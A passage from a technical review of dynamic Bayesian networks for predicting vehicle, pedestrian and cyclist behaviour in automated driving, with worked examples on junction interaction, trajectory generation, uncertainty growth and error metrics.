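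The driver acts on a guess about whether the road is clear, so the same intention can lead to different behaviour. A driver who intends to turn left will wait after noticing the ego vehicle, but may pull out in front of it if they haven't noticed it. A particle filter estimates the intention and the guess together from how the driver's car moves. If the filter predicts a left turn by a driver who thinks the road is clear, the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can.

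Hamlet and Crane simulated 1,000 encounters at a T-junction, with the ego vehicle travelling at about 48 kilometres per hour on the priority road. In 417 of them, the other driver pulled out and would have caused a collision if the ego vehicle had kept its speed. The network detected all 417, and braking prevented all but nine of the collisions. The network also gave 13 false alarms, in which the other driver noticed the ego vehicle and braked at the last moment. In a second run, the ego vehicle braked only when the other car entered its lane, and it avoided 47% of the collisions instead of 98%.

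The simulated driver followed the same kind of rules that the network assumed, which made the task easier than it would be with real drivers. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) later modelled a driver's and a pedestrian's awareness of each other in a joint network.

### Route, passing order and action

Schulz and colleagues combine many of these ideas in a network for junctions without traffic lights. The network divides each driver's decisions into a route, a passing order and an action. Schulz and colleagues later also ran it with Kalman filters.

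The software finds the possible routes by searching a digital map for every sequence of lanes that the driver could follow over the next 30 metres. At first, all the routes are equally probable. When a route reaches a fork, the software divides its particles among the branches.

The passing order matters wherever lanes overlap, in what Schulz and colleagues call conflict areas. For each vehicle that might cross or join the driver's route, the order records whether the driver intends to go before or after it. With two such vehicles, there are up to four possible orders. Because drivers do not know one another's routes, the software includes a conflict if any of the other vehicle's possible routes would cause one. It updates the list of orders as vehicles arrive at and leave the junction.

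A driver's action is an acceleration and a rate of turn, drawn from a distribution that depends on the driver's route and order, the map, and the states of all the vehicles. The filter uses 1,000 particles, each with a state, route, order and action for every vehicle.

### How hard will a driver accelerate or brake?

Schulz and colleagues calculate a separate limit on the driver's acceleration for each influence, such as the road or another vehicle. For the speed limit and the car in front, they use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 for simulating traffic:

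maximum acceleration = a × [1 − (v / u)⁴ − (g* / g)²]

g* = g₀ + T × v + v × (v − w) / (2√(a × b))

Here v is the car's speed, u the speed limit, w the speed of the car in front and g the gap between the two cars. The term (v / u)⁴ reduces the acceleration as the car approaches the speed limit. The term (g* / g)² reduces it further when the gap is small compared with g*, the gap the driver wants.

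The desired gap combines a minimum distance g₀ of 2 metres, the distance the car covers in a time T of 0.1 seconds, and an allowance for closing in on a slower car. The constants a and b are a comfortable acceleration of 0.7 and a comfortable deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared.

For a car travelling at 10 metres per second where the limit is 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second), the formula gives these results.

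| Car in front | Desired gap | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.51 m/s² |
| 20 m ahead at 10 m/s | 3.0 m | 0.50 m/s² |
| 20 m ahead at 8 m/s | 19.9 m | −0.18 m/s² |
| 20 m ahead at 5 m/s | 45.3 m | −3.1 m/s² |

The constants make a large difference. With a T of 0.1 seconds, a car following another at a steady 10 metres per second would stay only 3.5 metres behind it. Liebner and colleagues set T to 0.8 seconds, which gives about 12 metres. Schulz and colleagues use the formula as an upper limit on acceleration, which may explain their short time gap.

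The formula was designed mainly for motorways, so Schulz and colleagues added limits for bends and for crossing traffic. They assume that drivers keep their sideways acceleration below 2 metres per second squared, so the highest comfortable speed in a bend is the square root of the product of this limit and the bend's radius. A right turn with a radius of 8 metres allows 4 metres per second, and a left turn with a radius of 18 metres allows 6. The software works back from the bend to find the highest acceleration that still lets the driver slow down comfortably in time.

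At a conflict area, the limits depend on the passing order. As an invented example, a driver is 20 metres from the area at 8 metres per second, and a car with right of way is about to cross. To go second and leave a safe gap, the driver must not enter for 4.5 seconds, which requires an acceleration of at most −1.6 metres per second squared. To go first, the driver must cover 30 metres to clear the area within 3 seconds, which requires at least +1.3 metres per second squared. These accelerations differ so much that the driver's choice is soon clear from their speed.

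The model combines the influences by taking the lowest of the upper limits and the highest of the lower limits. If the speed limit allows an acceleration of up to +0.5, an approaching bend allows up to −0.4 and waiting for another car allows up to −1.6, the driver's upper limit is −1.6. The model then draws an acceleration from a bell curve centred a little below the upper limit, because the drivers Schulz and colleagues recorded tended to drive as fast as these limits allowed.

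### Waiting to turn left

Schulz and colleagues compared the joint network with a map-based model to test what modelling interaction adds. The map-based model uses the same map, speed limits and bends but treats each driver as if no other vehicles were present.

In a simulated scene, a driver who wants to turn left has to wait for a car with right of way, which blocks the routes to the left and straight on but not the route to the right. As the driver slows down, the map-based model predicts a right turn, because that turn is the tightest and requires the lowest speed. When the driver becomes too slow even for a right turn, the speed no longer fits any of the routes in the model. The few particles that the software adds from new measurements then dominate the estimate, and the probabilities of the routes fluctuate at random.

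In the joint network, the same behaviour instead lowers the probability of a right turn, because a driver turning right would have no reason to wait. Suppose a driver waits with probability 0.9 if the route is blocked and 0.05 if it is free. If the three routes are equally probable at first, waiting reduces the probability of a right turn to 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 0.03 and raises that of each of the other two routes to 0.49. Those two remain equally probable until the other car has gone and the driver begins to turn.

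Schulz and colleagues then changed the scene so that the driver turned left ahead of the other car. One version of the joint network assumed the driver would yield, so it predicted a right turn, the only route that does not require yielding. The full network first found that the driver was not slowing down enough to yield. When the driver then slowed for the bend, the straight route became unlikely, but the car was still too fast for a right turn. The network therefore correctly predicted a left turn ahead of the other car.

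They also recorded a real version of this reference's opening example, in which a driver slows down behind another car. The map-based model again predicted a right turn. The joint network gave the three routes equal probabilities until the car in front had gone, which is correct when the following car's speed contains no information about its route.

Modelling the car in front does not remove every error of this kind. Liebner and colleagues got their worst results when the car in front was turning right. When it stopped at the pedestrian crossing, some drivers squeezed past and others waited behind it, and Liebner's model did not include that choice.

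### Why was the average improvement small?

Schulz and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predicted trajectories in five real scenes with 15 vehicles in total. The scenes covered two four-way junctions, two T-junctions and a roundabout, some on public roads and some on a test track. The joint network was slightly more accurate than the map-based model, and also more accurate than a physics-based model that assumed a constant speed and rate of turn.

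One proposed explanation for the small difference in average error is that drivers spend little of the recorded time reacting to one another. This is plausible because the two models differ only in how they treat other vehicles, and are identical when no interaction takes place. If interaction affected 10% of the time steps and the joint network halved the error in those, the average error would fall by only 5%. The models' results were similar over the whole dataset, which contained even less interaction.

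Schulz and colleagues chose scenes where drivers interact for the detailed tests because these are the most dangerous. This is a reasonable way to test whether the mechanism works, but a test of 15 vehicles in selected scenes cannot show how often it would prevent a serious error in everyday driving.

### How quickly do the combinations multiply?

If three vehicles each have three possible routes, there are 3³ = 27 combinations of routes. Six vehicles have 729, and different passing orders add more. A filter with 1,000 particles starts with about 37 per combination for three vehicles and fewer than two for six, so it can easily lose the correct combination by chance. The prediction step also simulates a separate future for each remaining combination.

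For three vehicles with three routes each, Schulz and colleagues' program took about 0.3 seconds on a desktop processor to compute each time step, which covered 0.2 seconds of driving. It was therefore too slow to run in real time, although they had not optimised the code. In their review of interaction models, *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) write that researchers were still testing dynamic Bayesian networks offline and in the laboratory because the computation grows exponentially. One exception was a later junction model, which Lefèvre's group had tried with real passenger cars.

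Modelling interaction only between vehicles whose paths may conflict reduces the number of combinations. If six vehicles, each with three possible routes, form two separate groups of three, the software considers 27 + 27 = 54 combinations instead of 729. Wang and colleagues note that drivers often don't interact directly with others when they keep their lane on a motorway, or when they turn left at a junction where a traffic light holds back the oncoming cars. Checking for conflicts requires a rough forecast of where each vehicle will go, and an error in that forecast can put two vehicles in separate groups just before they meet.

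The software can also limit the number of vehicles it considers, using fixed rules or a neural network trained to pick out the relevant ones. This caps the computing time, but a vehicle outside the selection may still matter. For example, a car two places ahead may brake and force the car behind it to swerve into the ego vehicle's lane.

Simplifying the decisions also helps. Lefèvre and colleagues gave each driver a single intention to yield instead of one for every other vehicle. Six vehicles then need six yes-or-no variables rather than 30, but the model represents only whether a driver means to wait, not for whom. Gindele limited the length of the routes, which reduces the number of forks but leaves out decisions further ahead.

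### Drivers with right of way

Schulz and colleagues further reduced the number of combinations by assuming that a driver with right of way ignores vehicles that should yield, so only drivers without right of way need to choose a passing order. Their recordings supported this assumption, and it is reasonable for light traffic where everybody follows the rules.

However, drivers sometimes give up their right of way. Wang and colleagues describe a driver on a main road who slows down to let another car join from a slip road. The model of Schulz and colleagues does not include this behaviour. If the road ahead is clear, it can attribute the braking only to the road itself, such as a bend on the driver's route. It could therefore wrongly predict a turn, as the map-based model did for the waiting driver.

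The assumption also affects the ego vehicle's decisions. When the ego vehicle is waiting to join a busy road, the model predicts that nobody will make room, so the vehicle may wait much longer than a human driver would. Gindele's model is more flexible because right of way is only one of the features that influence a driver's action, and the model can learn from recordings how often drivers give way when they do not have to. Schulz and colleagues suggested simulating how other drivers would respond to each of the ego vehicle's possible plans, but this would help with joining a busy road only if the model allowed drivers with right of way to react.

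## How does an inferred manoeuvre become a predicted trajectory?

The ego vehicle's planning software checks whether two vehicles would be in the same place at the same time, so it needs positions at a series of future times. A manoeuvre probability, such as a 40% chance of a lane change, does not specify these positions. Researchers obtain them in two ways. Some use the network only for the manoeuvre probabilities and compute a trajectory for each manoeuvre with a separate motion model. Others run the network itself forward in time without new observations.

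### One path for each manoeuvre

With a separate motion model, the software repeats these steps after every filter update:

1. It takes the probability of each manoeuvre from the network.
2. For each manoeuvre it sets an end state, such as the centre of the next lane with no sideways speed, and a time for reaching it.
3. It draws a smooth path from the target vehicle's present state to the end state.
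4. It adds a margin around the path, because drivers carry out the same manoeuvre differently.
5. It gives the path a weight equal to the manoeuvre's probability.

A fifth-degree polynomial is a common choice for step 3, because its six coefficients can match the position, speed and acceleration at both ends. If a car starts in the centre of its lane with no sideways motion and moves over by D metres in T seconds, its sideways position is

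y(t) = D × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t / T

For a lane change of 3.5 metres in five seconds, this gives the following positions.

| Time | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved sideways | 0.20 m | 1.11 m | 2.39 m | 3.30 m | 3.50 m |

One second into the lane change, the car is only 20 centimetres from where it would be if the driver had stayed in the lane, so a mistake about the manoeuvre hardly matters yet. After three seconds the difference is 2.4 metres. If the lane change is already under way, the software starts the curve from the car's current offset and sideways speed, but it still has to estimate how long the driver will take to finish.

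On a bend, the sideways direction changes along the road. *A Review of Tracking, Prediction and Decision Making Methods for Autonomous Driving* (Leon and Gavrilescu, 2019) describes the usual solution, a coordinate system called the Frenet frame. One coordinate measures distance along the road's centre line, and the other measures distance to either side of it. The same lane-change formula then works on straight and curved roads, and the software converts the resulting path to map coordinates.

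*Bayesian, maneuver-based, long-term trajectory prediction and criticality assessment for driver assistance systems* (Schreier, Willert and Adamy, 2014) describes a system of this type, built to warn of collisions several seconds ahead. The system first estimates a probability for each manoeuvre of every vehicle in the scene, including lane changes, turns and following the road. It uses both causal and diagnostic evidence, as does the motorway network of Li and colleagues. A motion model for each manoeuvre then produces the trajectories. Reviews differ on whether the network is dynamic. Schreier and colleagues call it a Bayesian network, without the word "dynamic", so it is best classed as static. The motion models extend the forecast over time, and they work the same way whether or not the manoeuvre probabilities come from a network with linked time slices.

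The motion model can predict probabilities for many possible positions instead of a single path. *Multi-Modal Interaction-Aware Motion Prediction at Unsignalized Intersections* describes using a dynamic Bayesian network to infer drivers' intentions, taking account of their interactions, and Markov chains to predict their motion. A Markov chain for motion typically divides the road into cells and gives the probability of moving from each cell to the next ones in a single time step. The forecast is then a probability for every cell, which is convenient for checking collisions, but coarse cells make it less precise. Suppose the cells are 5 metres long, and in each half-second a car moves on by one cell with probability 0.6, or by none or two with probability 0.2 each. After four seconds, the standard deviation of its position is about 9 metres, even though its average speed stays at 10 metres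 per second.

### Why the alternatives stay separate

Suppose the network gives a 40% chance that the driver will move to a lane 3.5 metres away and a 60% chance that the driver will keep lane. Once the lane change would be complete, the average of the two forecasts is

0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.4 metres to the side

Neither manoeuvre ends there. A car 1.8 metres wide in that position would stick out about half a metre into the next lane. An ego vehicle using that lane would therefore plan for it to be partly blocked, when it will be either free or fully occupied.

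Software avoids this by storing the forecast as a mixture, a weighted set of alternatives. If drivers end up within about 0.3 metres of the centre of whichever lane they choose, the probability distribution of the sideways position y is

P(y) = 0.6 × N(0, 0.3²) + 0.4 × N(3.5, 0.3²)

where N(m, s²) is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Under this mixture, the chance that the car ends within half a metre of the 1.4-metre position is about 0.1%. A single bell curve with the same mean and overall spread gives 23%, more than for any other stretch of road one metre wide.

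The weights describe what the driver intends now, which may change before the forecast ends. In the invented lane-change template described earlier, a driver who is keeping lane beside a free gap begins a lane change in 1% of time slices. At 10 Hz, if the gap stays free, about 40% of such drivers will have begun one within five seconds (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A forecast omits these later lane changes if it extends a lane-keeping path to the horizon and gives it the current probability of lane keeping. The software can include them by adding paths on which the lane change begins later, but it then has many more paths to consider.

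### Running the network forward

A dynamic Bayesian network can generate values for its variables as well as estimate them, so the same model that interprets a driver's past motion can also simulate what comes next. Schulz and colleagues do this in their network for junctions. The procedure is the predict step of filtering, repeated without any updates:

1. The software starts from the latest belief. For each combination of the drivers' intentions, this supplies a probability and an estimated position, heading and speed for every vehicle.
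2. For each vehicle, it calculates an acceleration and a rate of turn from the driver's intentions, the map and the simulated states of all the vehicles.
3. It moves all the vehicles forward by one slice.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the prediction horizon.
5. It stores the set of paths, one for each vehicle, with the probability of the combination that produced them.

For step 3, let x and y be the vehicle's position, θ its heading and v its speed. With acceleration a, rate of turn ω and slices Δ seconds apart, the kinematic update equations are

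θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ωΔ

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aΔ

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (vₜΔ + ½aΔ²) × cos θₜ₊₁

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + (vₜΔ + ½aΔ²) × sin θₜ₊₁

The bracketed term is the distance the vehicle covers in the slice, and the cosine and sine divide it between the two directions. For example, a car enters a left turn at 5 metres per second, slowing by 1 metre per second squared and turning at 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second. With slices of 0.2 seconds, the equations give these values.

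| Time | Heading | Speed | Distance forward | Distance to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0° | 5.0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m |
| 0.2 s | 6° | 4.8 m/s | 0.98 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.4 s | 11° | 4.6 m/s | 1.90 m | 0.28 m |
| 0.6 s | 17° | 4.4 m/s | 2.76 m | 0.55 m |

These equations assume that a car always moves in the direction it faces and responds to steering instantly. Real cars slip a little in fast bends and respond with a delay. Schulz and colleagues concede that the model is simple but consider it good enough for prediction. That seems right at junction speeds, where the driver is a much larger source of error. If a driver brakes harder than expected by 0.5 metres per second squared, the car is more than 2 metres from its predicted position after three seconds. A 2022 model in *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics* uses a dynamic Bayesian network to cover both driver uncertainty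 and vehicle dynamics. Vehicle dynamics should matter more at higher speeds.

Running the whole network forward lets the simulated drivers keep reacting to each other. For example, two cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres apart, when the first starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the software predicts each car separately and assumes the second keeps its speed, it predicts a crash after 4.5 seconds, and a planner that relied on this forecast would prepare for an accident that almost any driver would avoid. If the simulated second driver instead starts to brake equally hard one second after the first, both cars stop with 10 metres between them.

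When a simulated driver has to leave a safe gap to a crossing car, the model of Schulz and colleagues calculates that gap as if the crossing car will hold its present speed. If that car then slows down, the driver responds in the next time slice but never anticipates the slowing, even where a bend makes it obvious.

To reduce computation, Schulz and colleagues run one simulation for each combination, starting from the average state of the particles that share it, instead of simulating every particle. This averaging removes the differences within a combination. If half of its particles have a driver at 6 metres per second and the other half at 10, the simulated driver starts at 8. The software also keeps each combination's probability fixed over the whole forecast, so this version does not capture drivers who change their minds either.

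Mistakes in a joint simulation can also spread from one vehicle to another. If the software wrongly predicts that car A will stop, the simulated driver of car B may stop behind it, making both forecasts wrong. Separate motion models avoid this only because they don't model how drivers react to each other.

### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

Small errors in the starting state become large errors in the forecast. An error in speed adds to the position error in proportion to time, and a constant error in acceleration adds in proportion to the square of time. If the standard deviations of position, speed and acceleration are σₚ, σᵥ and σₐ, and the errors are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the position along the road after t seconds is

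√(σₚ² + (σᵥt)² + (½σₐt²)²)

Suppose the uncertainties are 0.3 metres in position, 0.5 metres per second in speed and 0.5 metres per second squared in acceleration (invented values). The uncertainty in the predicted position is then 0.6 metres after one second, 2.7 metres after three and 6.7 metres after five. At five seconds, most of it comes from the unknown acceleration.

The uncertainty in predicted position depends heavily on how long an acceleration error lasts. If the simulation draws a new error every 0.2 seconds instead of keeping the same one throughout, the errors partly cancel, and acceleration contributes 1.4 metres to the standard deviation at five seconds instead of 6.3. Drivers who brake harder than expected usually continue to do so for a second or more, so a simulation with independent errors in every time slice can produce overconfident forecasts.

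Sideways uncertainty within a lane levels off because drivers steer back towards the centre. Suppose a driver corrects 10% of the offset in each time slice while random drift adds about 5 centimetres. The standard deviation then settles at about 11 centimetres, however long the horizon. On a straight road, most of the sideways uncertainty therefore comes from the driver's choice of lane, while most of the uncertainty along the road comes from speed.

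*A Probabilistic Architecture of Long-Term Vehicle Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses different information for each part of the prediction horizon. A dynamic Bayesian network infers the driver's intention from basic traffic rules and several measurements of the vehicle's motion. A Gaussian process then predicts the trajectory by combining the short-term forecast of a physical vehicle model with typical driving behaviour. This makes sense because physics is most reliable at the start of the forecast, and the driver's habits matter more later.

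A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. It treats positions at neighbouring times as strongly correlated and positions at distant times as nearly independent, and it returns a mean and a standard deviation for every moment. In a simple version with one exactly known position at time 0, the standard deviation after t seconds is

s × √(1 − exp(−t² / l²))

where s is the ordinary variation between drivers and l sets how quickly the correlation fades. With s = 1 metre and l = 2 seconds, it is 0.47 metres after one second, 0.80 after two and 0.99 after four. The uncertainty levels off at s instead of growing without limit. This is reasonable for deviations from a typical lane-change path, provided the driver really is making that lane change.

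Liu and colleagues tested the method on lane changes from a public dataset of everyday driving, and it predicted long-term trajectories better than the other methods they compared. Because the test included only lane changes, it did not measure how often the method would predict a lane change for a driver who stays in lane. The NGSIM test by Li and colleagues probably had the same limitation.

To deal with growing uncertainty, an industry white paper summarised by Leon and Gavrilescu recommends predicting only a short time ahead and relying on physics where possible. It also advises planning for the worst behaviour that can reasonably be expected of other road users, rather than the worst that is physically possible. For a car waiting at a junction, that might mean allowing for the driver to pull out a little late, but not to accelerate straight at the ego vehicle.

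### Average and final displacement error

The two usual measures of a predicted trajectory compare it with the path the vehicle actually took. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all n steps of the forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1 / n) × Σ distance(predictedₖ, actualₖ), with k running from 1 to n

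FDE = distance(predictedₙ, actualₙ)

Suppose the forecast is lane keeping but the driver makes the five-second lane change from the first table, and the forecast position along the road is correct. With one step per second, the ADE is 2.1 metres and the FDE is 3.5 metres. If the forecast stops after three seconds, the ADE falls to 1.2 metres and the FDE to 2.4 metres. These errors are smaller only because the horizon is shorter, so errors from different horizons cannot be compared.

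Many studies instead report the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the mean squared distance. The RMSE gives more weight to large errors. For distances of 0, 0, 0 and 4 metres, the mean is 1 metre and the RMSE is 2 metres.

A mixture is harder to score than a single trajectory. Schulz and colleagues weight the squared error of each alternative by its probability, add up the results and take the square root. Other studies count only the error of the alternative closest to what happened. The final errors for the 40% lane change, in metres, are as follows.

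| Forecast | Driver keeps lane | Driver changes lane |
|---|---|---|
| Average path, 1.4 m to the side | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Most probable path only | 0 | 3.5 |
| Both paths, weighted by probability | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Both paths, closest one counted | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted measure, the useful forecast with two alternatives scores worse than the average path, whichever manoeuvre the driver chooses. If only the closest path counts, a forecast gets a perfect score when that path matches the driven one, even if the network gave it a probability of 1%. Schulz and colleagues also report how probable the measured positions were under the forecast. Such a measure can penalise the average path for predicting a position where neither manoeuvre ends.

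### Does knowing the intention improve the trajectory?

The clearest test is to run the same motion model with and without the inferred intention. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Prediction of Intention and Trajectory in Automated Driving*, did this with a Transformer, a neural network that processes sequences. Their dynamic Bayesian network represents the lane-changing intentions of both the subject vehicle and a surrounding vehicle, so one driver's intention can influence the other's. It predicts the probability that the surrounding vehicle will change lane, which the Transformer combines with its other inputs to predict the trajectory.

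On NGSIM recordings, the intention probabilities reduced the Transformer's RMSE by 5.61% to 10.8%. For an initial error of 4 metres, that would be a reduction of 22 to 43 centimetres. This modest gain is not surprising, because a Transformer can already pick up much of the same evidence from the vehicle's recent motion.

Hao and colleagues also compared their network with a version that leaves out the interaction between intentions. Including the interaction improved average accuracy at predicting intentions by 4.22%. Li and colleagues had found that neighbouring vehicles had almost no influence in their network on data from the same collection. The two results are compatible because Hao and colleagues' network uses other drivers' intentions, while Li and colleagues' uses whether the nearest car is slower or faster. But the trajectory test compares only predictions made with and without intention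 probabilities, so it does not show how much of the reduction in RMSE comes from modelling interaction.

How the probabilities enter the Transformer may also matter. If a network outputs a single path and is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction for a 40% chance of a lane change is close to the average path, 1.4 metres to the side. This would lower its RMSE, but the car is unlikely to end up there. Some purely neural predictors also use one network to classify the manoeuvre and another to generate the path, including the one in *A dual-layer network architecture for long-term trajectory prediction in unstructured scenarios*.

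The comparison by Hao and colleagues is informative because both versions of the Transformer used the same dataset, as did the three models that Schulz and colleagues ran on their five recorded scenes. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Schulz and colleagues predicted vehicle movements at junctions and scored weighted alternatives, whereas Hao and colleagues predicted lane changes on motorways and reported an ordinary RMSE. Raskoti, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *MIAT*, also used NGSIM to test a Transformer that accounts for manoeuvre intentions, but ranking it against the model of Hao and colleagues would also require the same test vehicles, length of observed history and prediction horizon.

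## How are pedestrians and cyclists modelled?

Pedestrians have no lanes to follow, and they can stop or turn within a single step. Someone walking towards the road moves in much the same way whether they will cross or wait at the kerb. The difference may appear only in the last half-second, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about seven metres. The forecast also has to be precise. Kooij, Schneider and colleagues (2014) point out in *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction* that an error of 30 centimetres can change whether a pedestrian appears to be in the car's path.

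The ego vehicle needs clues besides the pedestrian's motion, such as where the pedestrian is looking, how far they are from the kerb and whether a car is coming. Kooij and colleagues combined these clues in a dynamic Bayesian network for a pedestrian who is about to cross in front of a car with right of way.

### Switching between walking and standing

The lower part of the network is a switching linear dynamical system. It has several linear equations of motion, and a discrete variable selects the one that applies in each time slice. Here the variable M has two values, walking and standing. With x for the pedestrian's position across the road, v for their personal walking speed and Δ for the length of a slice, the equations are

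walking: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + Δ × v + noise

standing: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + noise

The model keeps the pedestrian's walking speed in the state while they stand still, so it assumes that they walk as fast as before when they set off again.

In the basic version of such a system, the probability of stopping is the same in every time slice, regardless of the pedestrian's position or any approaching traffic. The filter can therefore detect a stop only after the measurements have begun to deviate from those expected of walking. In Kooij and colleagues' recordings, this version on average assigned a higher probability to standing than to walking only after the pedestrian had reached the kerb.

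### Has the pedestrian seen the car?

The upper part of the network makes the chance of stopping depend on the situation. It has four hidden yes-or-no variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| S | The pedestrian is looking at the vehicle now | Direction of the head in the camera image |
| H | The pedestrian has seen the vehicle at some point | None: H is "yes" once S has been "yes" |
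| C | The situation is critical | Smallest distance between the two if both keep their present velocity |
| K | The pedestrian is at the kerb | Distance to the kerb |

H, C and K are parents of M. If X stands for position and walking speed together, the hidden variables in one slice contribute the factors

P(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁) × P(Hₜ | Hₜ₋₁, Sₜ) × P(Cₜ | Cₜ₋₁) × P(Kₜ | Kₜ₋₁) × P(Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Cₜ, Kₜ) × P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

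Each measurement, including the measured position, adds one more factor that depends only on its own hidden variable.

The variable H carries forward information from earlier time steps that the Markov assumption would otherwise exclude. This lets the network account for a pedestrian who glances at the car and then looks straight ahead, but still knows that it is coming.

Eight image classifiers each respond to one head direction, with the directions spaced 45 degrees apart. If the head is far away or in shadow, all eight respond weakly, so the image hardly changes the probability of S.

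The smallest distance shows whether the pedestrian and the car are on a collision course. Suppose a pedestrian is 3 metres from the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, while the car approaches at 10 metres per second. If the car is 20 metres from the crossing point, both arrive after two seconds and the smallest distance is zero. If the car is 40 metres away, the pedestrian crosses first and the distance never falls below about 3 metres.

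### One slice, step by step

Kooij and colleagues used 16 slices per second, so a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 10 centimetres per slice. The other numbers in this example are invented. The pedestrian has been walking so far and the situation is certainly critical. The probability is 0.6 that they have seen the car and 0.7 that they are at the kerb. A walking pedestrian stops in the next slice with probability 0.3 if they have seen the car, the situation is critical and they are at the kerb, and with probability 0.01 otherwise.

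The predict step gives a probability of standing of

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 + (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) × 0.01 ≈ 0.132

The camera now reports that the pedestrian has moved only 2 centimetres, with a typical error of 8 centimetres. On a bell curve of that width, relative to its peak, the measurement has a likelihood of 0.97 for standing and 0.61 for walking. The update step gives

(0.132 × 0.97) / (0.132 × 0.97 + 0.868 × 0.61) ≈ 0.19

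If the chance of stopping had been 0.01 regardless of the situation, the same measurement would have given a stopping probability of only 0.016. The short movement also raises the probability that the pedestrian has seen the car from 0.60 to 0.63, because people who have seen it are more likely to stop. The motion can therefore improve this estimate when the image of the head is unclear.

The last step, called collapse, stops the number of bell curves from doubling in every time slice. The software merges the curves into two, one for a pedestrian who is walking now and one for a pedestrian who is standing. Each merged curve has the same mean and spread as the mixture it replaces. Kooij and colleagues call the method assumed density filtering, and it extends Boyen and Koller's approximation to continuous variables.

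### A forecast of one crossing

To predict one second ahead, the software repeats the predict and collapse steps 16 times without new images. The only evidence it updates is the distance to the kerb, which it calculates from the predicted position. Stopping therefore becomes more likely as the simulated pedestrian gets closer to the kerb.

Suppose the pedestrian in the example is 1 metre from the kerb. If they keep walking, they will be 0.6 metres into the road after one second. Let "at the kerb" mean the last half metre, which takes five slices to cross. A pedestrian who has seen the car then stops before the road with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. If the probability that they have seen it is 0.1, the probability of a stop is about 0.08, ignoring the small chance that they stop for another reason. A clear glance at the car might raise the probability that they have seen it to 0.9. The probability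 of a stop would then rise to about 0.75 before the pedestrian had slowed down.

In one recorded sequence, every version of the model predicted 1.25 seconds before the pedestrian stopped that he would go on walking. He then noticed the car. At 0.56 seconds before the stop, the full network predicted his final position best, because it predicted a stop at the kerb. The version without context still gave a fairly high probability to a position too far ahead.

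### What each variable added

Kooij and colleagues tested the model on 58 sequences recorded by a stereo camera behind a car's windscreen, with four men as pedestrians at eight locations. The sequences last 7.15 seconds on average, or about seven minutes in total. The drivers and pedestrians were told what to do, and nobody was in danger. They tested the model on each sequence in turn after training it on the others.

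The table gives the average logarithm of the probability density that each version assigned to the pedestrian's true position one second later. Higher is better, and a difference of 0.7 means the density was about twice as high. The averages cover roughly the last second before the pedestrian reached the kerb.

| Situation | No context | Has seen (H) | Critical (C) | H and C | H, C and kerb (K) |
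|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not critical, car not seen, crosses | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Not critical, car seen, crosses | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.47 | −0.45 | −0.53 |
| Critical, car not seen, crosses | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.59 | −0.34 | −0.48 |
| Critical, car seen, stops | −1.26 | −1.13 | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.33 |
| Critical, car seen, crosses anyway | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.90 |

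Nearly all the benefit of context came when the pedestrian stopped. Knowing that the pedestrian had seen the car then raised the score by 0.13, while knowing that the situation was critical raised it by 0.46. The two together raised it by 0.56, and adding information about the kerb raised it by another 0.37. Kooij and colleagues did not test the kerb information alone. Compared with using no context, the full network reduced the error in the predicted position by up to 39 centimetres. A difference of 30 centimetres can determine whether a pedestrian is in the car's path.

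When the pedestrian crossed, the full network did slightly worse than the version without context, even in the most dangerous of the normal situations, where the pedestrian walks out without having seen the car. Some images of the head were ambiguous, so the network assigned some probability to the pedestrian stopping. Its predictions improved as the pedestrian approached the kerb without slowing down.

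A plain Kalman filter with a single equation of motion scored about −1.9 in every situation. A stronger method, which matched each pedestrian's movements to a database of recorded ones, was about as accurate as the network but took 670 milliseconds per image, compared with the network's 200. Even 200 milliseconds is too slow for a camera that delivers an image every 62 milliseconds, although finding the head and the kerb took half of that time.

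### Cyclists who may turn left

*Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics* (Kooij, Flohr and colleagues, 2019) uses the same structure for a cyclist riding ahead of the ego vehicle towards a junction. The two kinds of motion are going straight on and turning left, each at a constant velocity. A raised arm replaces the pedestrian's glance, and the junction replaces the kerb. The situation is critical if the car would soon overtake the cyclist. The network also records whether the arm has been up, because cyclists often lower it before they turn.

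Cyclists are faster than pedestrians, so an error in predicting their direction leads to a larger error in position. One second after turning by 45 degrees, a cyclist riding at 18 kilometres per hour is 3.8 metres from where they would have been on a straight course.

The cyclist recordings, also staged, consist of 51 tracks with about six minutes of riding in total. No other road users were nearby, and the cyclist had instructions on whether to signal and whether to turn. In *Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models*, Pool, Kooij and Gavrila (2021) later retrained the network on these tracks. The network's average error when predicting one second ahead was between 23 and 39 centimetres.

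Pool and colleagues also gave the three clues to a neural network, which shows how useful they are in another type of model. The network's average error in typical situations was 49 centimetres without the clues, 34 or 35 with one or two of them, and 33 with all three, so the clues carry much of the same information.

### Traffic signals and attentive drivers

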